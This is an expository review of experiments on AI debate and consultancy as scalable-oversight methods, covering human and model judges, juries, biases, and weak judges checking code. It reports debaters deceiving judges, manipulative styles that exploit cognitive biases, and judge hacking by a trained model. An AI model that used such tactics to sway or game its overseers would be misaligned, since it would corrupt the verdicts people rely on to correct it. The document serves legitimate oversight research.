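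The writers had worked separately, so none had answered another's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added written rebuttals. Its 16 judges, the better half of a pool of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the selected passages, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant.

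In both experiments, the judges could look for the answer themselves, which left the debaters less to contribute.

### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations, so a debater could misinterpret the story but couldn't pass off an invented line as a quotation. The judge saw an average of 3.5% of the story over a debate.

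After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Being 90% sure costs 0.15 points if the judge is right and 3.3 if the judge is wrong, so there is a strong reason not to exaggerate.

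Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was imperfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy several months after it began collecting debates, and some participants had changed. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. By this measure, consultancy judges would have scored better on average if they had stopped at the start and answered 50%.

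Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants.

### Choosing the most persuasive argument

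In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, chose the one it thought most likely to convince a judge. This made the debaters more persuasive without further training.

A program compared every quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked it verified or unverified. The judge was supposed to trust only verified quotations. Each debate lasted three rounds, and each debate or consultancy had a total limit of 900 words.

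The team began with 30 human judges and kept the 21 who best agreed with each other and explained their decisions. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions in the main test. The figure for people without any help comes from a separate test of 24 questions.

| Experiment | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
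| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo experts | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo experts | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the debaters who won more often overall. The judge was therefore more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other.

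In consultancy, by contrast, selecting the most persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate, because it helped consultants more when they were wrong. A consultant can leave out the passage that would expose a false answer, but in a debate the opponent has read the same story and has an incentive to show the judge that passage.

Human judges also did worse in debates between weaker models, which supports the trend. But all the models had training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. Michael and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their human debaters, who may have given up too easily or failed to find the best dishonest strategies.

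Much of the judges' accuracy seems to have come from the verified quotations. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy fell when debaters had to argue without quotations and rose above the usual level when they could give only quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, because otherwise a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct.

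### The errors that remained

Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had used quotations poorly, often by missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. Some verdicts had more than one cause.

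Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern among about two dozen wrong debate verdicts. The honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of them, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. A minimum number of rounds would prevent that mistake. Letting judges ask questions between rounds may not help much, since Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask them.

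When consultancy judges erred, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of cases in the earlier study and 74% in the later one. If a consultant offers no evidence against its answer, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. An opponent in a debate can reveal any such evidence it finds.

Judges' confidence helped to identify errors, but not perfectly. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that 65% of verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. They also found that combining up to six judgements on the same question raised accuracy to as much as 98%, but couldn't say whether this mainly corrected mistakes by judges or by honest debaters.

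### A consultant who is wrong half the time

The even split between right and wrong answers can lower a consultancy judge's accuracy considerably. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of arguments for right answers and 40% of arguments for wrong ones. If the consultant is wrong half the time, this judge is right 75% of the time. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge is right 87% of the time. A judge who accepts everything this second consultant says is right 90% of the time.

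Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend, and training it to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, training will reward even a deceptive consultant for choosing them. Roger gave a 70% probability that this method would beat debate on QuALITY.

A researcher who worked on the debate experiments replied that the even split was deliberate, because the experiments were meant to measure how much a judge learns from each method. In the example above, the judge who accepts everything gets the best result without supervising the consultant. The researcher added that training would also teach debaters to choose the answers most likely to win, so open consultancy should be compared with a form of debate that lets debaters choose their answers.

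Another commenter doubted that, without an opponent, true answers are easier to defend than false ones. Someone could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge shown only one might accept it, whichever it was, but would have to choose if shown both.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. The judges, which were language models, answered reading questions correctly more often overall in open consultancy. But when the expert had chosen the wrong answer, they were much more likely to notice in open debate. Open consultancy may therefore be the better way to get an answer from a model that is usually right, but in training it is more likely to reward the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*,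 used open consultancy with people who knew that the model was usually right.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes comparing the reward an expert gets for defending the true answer with the reward it gets for defending the false one. This measure doesn't depend on how often the expert is right. In the example, the judge accepts true answers more often than false ones, so the expert does better by telling the truth.

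Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, strengthened consultancy in another way, by using a consultant for each answer. Their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on earlier human verdicts, was right 68% of the time with one consultant. Its accuracy was 72% when it judged the two consultants separately and the results were averaged, 75% when it read both sets of arguments together, and 77% in debate, where each side could also answer the other.

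Most of the nine-point gap between ordinary consultancy and debate therefore came from hearing both sides. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-round debates. This counts somewhat against the original case for debate, which relies on honest debaters refuting lies. However, the debaters were small models and may have been poor at refutation.

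### A missing story is different from a difficult argument

The judges in these experiments were capable of answering most of the questions, but the experimenters did not let them read the story. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it had the full text, compared with 76% when it judged a debate. Kenton and colleagues call this kind of limit artificial, so they added questions on which the judge had all the information.

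Khan and colleagues had tried debates without hidden information and found no benefit. Claude 2, a less capable model, answered general knowledge and exam questions no better after a debate between two copies of GPT-4 than without one. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best simpler method on nine of ten tests. Debaters assigned a false answer on such tests often conceded or revealed that it was false. On very hard science questions, they knew too little to argue well.

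Debates about stories the judge had not read suited these models better, because a long story usually contains passages that seem to support each answer. The positive results therefore come from a task that the experimenters recommended partly because their debaters could do it. The judges of the human debates also began with almost no opinion about the answer, unlike people who already have strong beliefs about a question.

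### What the verdict decided

The judge could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and decided which of two supplied answers better fitted those quotations. Accuracy still depended on the judge. When Khan and colleagues showed the same debates to different models, GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer more often than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Michael and colleagues scored their judges against the test's answer key and told them to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Debaters, who had read the story, rated that answer as completely ambiguous in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%. In those cases, a judge could score well by predicting the writer's choice even if the story didn't support it.

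## Human judges with wrong beliefs and exploitable biases

Unlike the judges in the QuALITY debates, people already have beliefs about most important questions. Irving and colleagues listed this in 2018 as one of their reasons to worry about debate. If Alice opens with a false claim that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In a short debate, Bob has little room to argue for those premises too.

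### Little-known science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who were often wrong to begin with. The ten topics were scientific and technical developments that most people haven't followed, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, exascale computers and synthetic embryo models. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general ones. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and later concluded that such flights weren't viable.

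Each participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the two specific statements, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and didn't know what the judge believed.

Before the debate, 38 of the 92 judges (41.3%) chose the right specific statement. Afterwards, 53 did (57.6%). The gain is statistically significant, but guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the judges began below chance and ended only a little above it. If all 92 had guessed, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The judges began below chance mainly because 45 of them held the wrong general belief, and only nine of those 45 chose the right specific statement.

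The way individual judges switched answers is evidence that the debates did more than confuse everyone into guessing, which would also have raised accuracy from 41% towards 50%. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one. Only four of the 38 who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one, whereas about 19 would have done so if they had all been guessing.

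The judges' earlier beliefs still mattered a great deal. Among judges with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though this group's gain alone was not statistically significant. Among those with the right general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. After reading debates on the same topics, the two groups were still 26 points apart.

Another 80 participants took part in a consultancy with a single copy of Claude Opus 4.5. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than among the debate judges, who rose from 58 to 68. The comparison between the groups isn't quite even, because the consultancy group's accuracy started ten points higher and had less room to improve.

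Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one question helps judges answer another. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the difference was not significant, and the 95% interval for the final accuracy is 49% to 67%.

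Unlike in the QuALITY experiments, no software verified what the debaters said, so judges had to decide which of two confident accounts to believe. Khan and colleagues had limited their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, and this result suggests that debate can help somewhat without it. The answer key is a weakness, though, because the researchers wrote the debated statements themselves and no expert in the relevant fields checked them. For example, they counted as true the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a careful judge might doubt.

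### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. They assessed specific claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

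| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and skeptical judges by about seven points from where they started. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for skeptical ones, but these figures are the gaps between final accuracy with debate and with consultancy. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The 4.7-point gap for skeptical judges is not statistically significant.

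Much of the harm in consultancy came when a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49% of those judges kept the right answer. In a debate, the opponent would have defended it.

For people with wrong beliefs, these results look better than those of Carro and colleagues, but the two experiments tested different things. In the science debates, a wrong general belief pointed directly to the wrong specific answer. In the COVID-19 debates, skeptical judges were right at the start almost as often as mainstream judges (62.0% compared with 64.2%). Rahman and colleagues therefore show that debate works about equally well for people with opposing outlooks, but not that it can overcome an outlook that leads people to the wrong answer.

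Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between their stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better. As in the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, consultancy judges would have scored better by always saying 50%, which gives a score of 0.25.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with copies of GPT-4o instructed to imitate them, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters knew whom each copy was imitating, these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o with no such instructions. Rahman and colleagues suggest using judges of this kind to supervise other AI systems. But the imitations were poor substitutes for particular people.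 They gave the same verdict as the human judges in only 66% of debates, while two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% and unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time.

### Model judges with and without assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also used language models to judge their science debates. Some models had no instruction about what to believe. Others had a prompt that assigned them a general belief, which was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, so their accuracy before the debate was close to 50%.

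| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. Some smaller models did much worse with debate. For example, Gemma 3 4B without an assigned belief fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

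With Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to reinforce the belief assigned in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for copies with the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for copies with the wrong one. However, the prompt included instructions both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to change position if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A copy that kept to the wrong answer may have been following the first instruction.

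The results without assigned beliefs avoid this problem but are still mixed. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so a debate had little to add, and a persuasive case for the false statement could change a correct answer to a wrong one. That would also explain why GPT-4-Turbo gained so much from debates about stories it hadn't seen.

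### Manipulation in detective stories

A judge with no prior belief may still respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories whose culprits were known. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often blamed. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate about a story they had not read and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

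In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit one bias: giving too much weight to early information, preferring longer arguments, overlooking fallacies, or trusting technical language. The manipulating side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, the manipulating side would win about 59% of debates. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judges could be manipulated this way, but it provides little evidence about which bias was responsible.

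Before people saw the manipulated debates, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation selected for success on models, not of a typical attempt. This may be closer to what a trained debater could achieve, because training also favours whatever wins. A debater trained on human verdicts might do even better, since what sways a model doesn't always sway a person.

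A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote the manipulating side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was answering arguments the judge never saw. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater who relies on a fallacy gives the opponent an easy way to win. This experiment measured how judges respond when nobody points out the fallacy, which is too narrow a test to show that debate as a whole is "compromised". The result still matters for protocols that limit replies and for any debate in which the opponent doesn't notice the manipulation.

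When asked after the verdict, only 30% of judges correctly named the side that had used a manipulative style. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but judges may also be more willing to call a debater biased after voting against that debater.

Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. This difference is hard to interpret because the study used only four stories. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each debate in both orders.

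Some judges also explained their decisions. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence behind each argument, much as written criteria have made legal decisions more consistent. The judges who focused on physical evidence may have been more careful in other ways too, so a checklist might not improve accuracy as much.

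The debaters in this study manipulated judges because they were instructed to. Even without such instructions, training can produce judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. For example, Kenton and colleagues saw a model learn to announce that the judge was already convinced.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits illustrates on a small scale what debaters can do to a judge that never changes. Debate raised the accuracy of the judge, a classifier, from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge's mistakes were scattered across many pairs of digits.

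Debate removed most of the scattered mistakes, because the honest debater could reveal pixels that distinguished the true digit from the false one. The lies that still worked clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The liar could find these lies because each debater chose its moves by simulating thousands of continuations and checking the judge's verdict on each. The liar also had nine false digits to try for every image, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for the liar if any one succeeded.

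The experimenters deliberately kept the judge fixed. Retraining it on the pixels the debaters chose would probably have corrected some of these mistakes, but only because the experimenters knew every digit, and debate is meant for questions whose correct answers aren't known.

The clustered mistakes are systematic errors, which a judge makes predictably on some kind of claim or argument, so a debater can exploit them. Random errors have no pattern to exploit. If a judge gives the wrong verdict in 10% of debates at random, an honest debater who would otherwise always win wins 90% of the time, and a liar wins 10%. Over many debates, honesty earns far more reward, so training should still favour it.

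Suppose another judge also errs on 10% of ordinary questions, but always on the same kind, such as claims about probability. This judge would look equally accurate on a test. But if a debater can steer most arguments towards probability, the judge may be wrong in most debates. The judge who wrongly believed that 57 was prime had the same weakness.

Adding judges helps with random errors. If five judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only when at least three of them err in the same debate. The probability is

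10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. If all five share the same error, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, exactly like a single judge. Intermediate cases are closer to the second result than they may appear. Suppose all five judges are wrong about the same 5% of questions, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring the total to 10%. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, and no number of extra judges with the same flaw can bring this below 5%.

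These figures assume an ordinary mix of questions, which debaters trained to win have a reason to change. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimisation will cause a similar problem when AI agents do safety research, by leaving their mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to deal with systematic errors without identifying them. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes.

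If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors in any set of that size. If people are wrong about no more than a fraction ε, their actual errors can't make a false argument win, because Bob could have corrected all of them.

Bob's set may be too large to write down, so the post suggests saving a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy whether to reject each human answer. The judge can test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. This is another use of cross-examination, and it requires the copy to have worked out a great deal in advance.

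The difficulty is which questions the fraction is measured over. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily encounter. Trained debaters might steer almost every argument towards strange questions within that 1%, so people would be wrong in most debates even though the 1% estimate was correct. If Bob's limit instead applies to the questions that come up in debates, he can't correct that many errors.

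A commenter raised the opposite problem for an honest Alice. The questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might stay within his limit and still overrule every answer she needs.

Another comment asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply suggested that larger teams with more expertise and time could check a sample. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. The reply acknowledged that this second method would set ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

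### Juries with different blind spots

Several researchers have proposed juries instead. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, with more weight for those who had shown they judged well. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that Irving posted in August 2025 for The Alignment Project, asks whether it would help to weight judges by confidence, pool their answers or let them discuss a case first. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) names biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

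Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors in judging can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury, whose members don't share the same errors, may reduce this risk. For example, if only one of five jurors is swayed by technical language, a debater who uses it gains one vote and still loses. Carro and colleagues set out to test this argument for diverse juries.

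Diversity among jurors makes exploitable errors rarer but doesn't remove them. If five jurors each err independently on 10% of questions, the majority is wrong on about 0.9%, and a debater who can identify those questions can still aim for them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial to test a jury on the worst claims that debaters could steer it towards, not only on average ones.

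The best results for human juries come from answers that people gave separately. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote gave the right answer in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debates and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave the right answer in 33 groups (45.8%) before and 47 (65.3%) afterwards. Both gains were statistically significant.

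Individual judges in the experiments that supplied these groups were right about 59% of the time after a debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from the debates, and voting added a few points. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups than an ordinary majority did. The method is still plausible because confident judges were right more often. In a larger pool of debate judges, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among those who put their confidence at 75 or higher.

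In half of the groups, at least two of the three judges held the wrong general belief. Confidence-weighted voting raised accuracy in these groups from 19.4% to 44.4%, but they still gave the wrong answer more often than the right one.

Discussion didn't help people judge debates more accurately. In one experiment, 127 judges talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, 105 people each discussed the case with two language models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

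Carro and colleagues could test many more arrangements with model judges, and their results show how much a jury depends on having members who differ from one another. When every juror was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the jury from three to seven made no significant difference. Requiring three copies to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors in the minority often gave way whether or not the majority was right. In three-member juries that didn't have to agree, lone jurors gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time.

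Discussion did improve juries of seven drawn from several models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The jurors' prompts also gave them different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the models or the backgrounds caused the improvement. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in these mixed juries, although voting had worked better than seeking consensus in juries made up of copies of a single model.

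Judges that run on different models may not be very independent either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when model judges debated a case among themselves, their biases grew stronger after the first round.

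Better ways of combining votes help when only some jurors are unreliable. If jurors give numerical scores, a single corrupted juror can shift the average by any amount. *RoPoLL*, a paper presented in 2026, describes a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. The method can't correct an error that most jurors share, which is the kind of error a debater would look for.

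None of the debaters in these jury experiments was looking for errors that the jurors shared. Those in the study by Carro and colleagues argued for assigned statements, had no training on verdicts and didn't know what their judges believed. The results therefore measure how juries do on an ordinary mix of questions. The harder test that Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for would need debaters who can learn which errors the jurors have in common.

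## Weak model judges checking code and logic puzzles

A judge who can see the whole question, and so doesn't need a debater to quote from a hidden story, may still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps in this case, using language models as both debaters and judges.

The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine tests. In three of the tests, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, graduate-level science and formal logic, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

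When the experimenters assigned each AI the answer it had to defend, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. A judge answering alone was harder to beat. On text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, only GPT-3.5 clearly did better with a debate than alone. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as capable as the debaters. Gemma 7B didn't benefit from debate even when the debaters could quote an article it hadn't seen.

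The logic puzzles suggest one reason. Each puzzle states some facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks what follows from them. Kenton and colleagues read 12 of these debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had given the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the real flaw in the other side's argument. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to lower their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning.

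In the study's open debates, one debater was supposed to choose which side to argue. Instead, the experimenters looked up which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly, and treated the debater assigned to that answer as the one that had chosen it. On questions with no hidden information, judges were about as accurate overall in open debate as in open consultancy. But the opponent had to object whether the answer was right or wrong, so the judge could learn nothing from the mere fact that it objected.

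### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues removed that requirement in May 2026. In their version, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. After two rounds of speeches, the judge, who sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, decides whether the solution is correct. Both debaters can win or both can lose, unlike in the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed. Elasky and colleagues compare this setup with open consultancy, using the same proposer.

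The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply it to a new grid with every cell correct. The judge couldn't run the programs, so it had to assess them by reading the code.

Most of the proposers' solutions were correct, so a judge who approved everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect",

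F1 = 2 × (times the judge applied the label rightly) / (times the judge applied it + times it was true)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 120/160 = 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Consultancy | Debate | Change in points |
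|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

Only the three large gains are statistically significant. The 95% intervals for the other two changes include gains of at most about four points.

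About half of the gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended on instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example. With a simpler prompt that left out these instructions, the consultancy score rose to 0.774 but the debate score rose only to 0.847, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Even with the original instructions, the judge could still check badly. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that a line in the program explicitly prevented.

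Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 debates between people, raised two objections to a post on the same experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026). In one, he worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more often and macro-F1 gives a lower score to a judge who favours one verdict, even when both judges are guessing. The reply showed that plain accuracy had also risen with debate, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by about 11 for Gemini and Opus.

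Michael also said the method didn't sound like adversarial debate and was closer to a "scaffolded grader", and the authors agreed that it wasn't adversarial. No model had a reason to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so the results don't show whether these judges could resist a critic trying to mislead them.

### Fewer wrong answers approved

Debate's gain over consultancy came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge approved a wrong solution in 16.0% of all cases in consultancy and 8.7% in debate. The figure fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Wrongful rejections changed by less than three percentage points in each pairing. If the verdicts were used as rewards, approving a wrong solution would teach the proposer to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one would only withhold a reward.

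Part of this difference arises because an unopposed defence can mislead the judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 model judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often, on average, when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade had about the same effect as plain ones.

A judge who sees the solution but no speeches is therefore a useful second baseline. Debate also beat this baseline in the three successful pairings, where judges scored 0.661, 0.719 and 0.621 from the solution alone. Unlike the other two judges, Opus 4.5 was too ready to reject correct grids when it saw only the solution, and these mistakes made up 21% of all its verdicts. Seeing the critic's assessment cut them to under 1%, although the judge then approved slightly more wrong grids.

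The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and the estimated cost of a Gemini debate fell from 49 cents to 13 cents per puzzle. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. Rebuttals may matter more when debaters optimise their answers against a judge. Arcadia Alignment found in 2026 that adding a rebuttal in this setting made the selected answers more accurate on code and grid puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs.

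A second consultant did not replace the critic's role. Adding one that wrote and defended its own solution made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller pairing's score by 5.6 points. In the reading experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, two consultants provided most of debate's benefit, but they defended opposite answers, so the judge could compare their cases. On the code problems, both consultants could be wrong, and neither looked for faults in the other's work.

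### Checking an objection or taking someone's word

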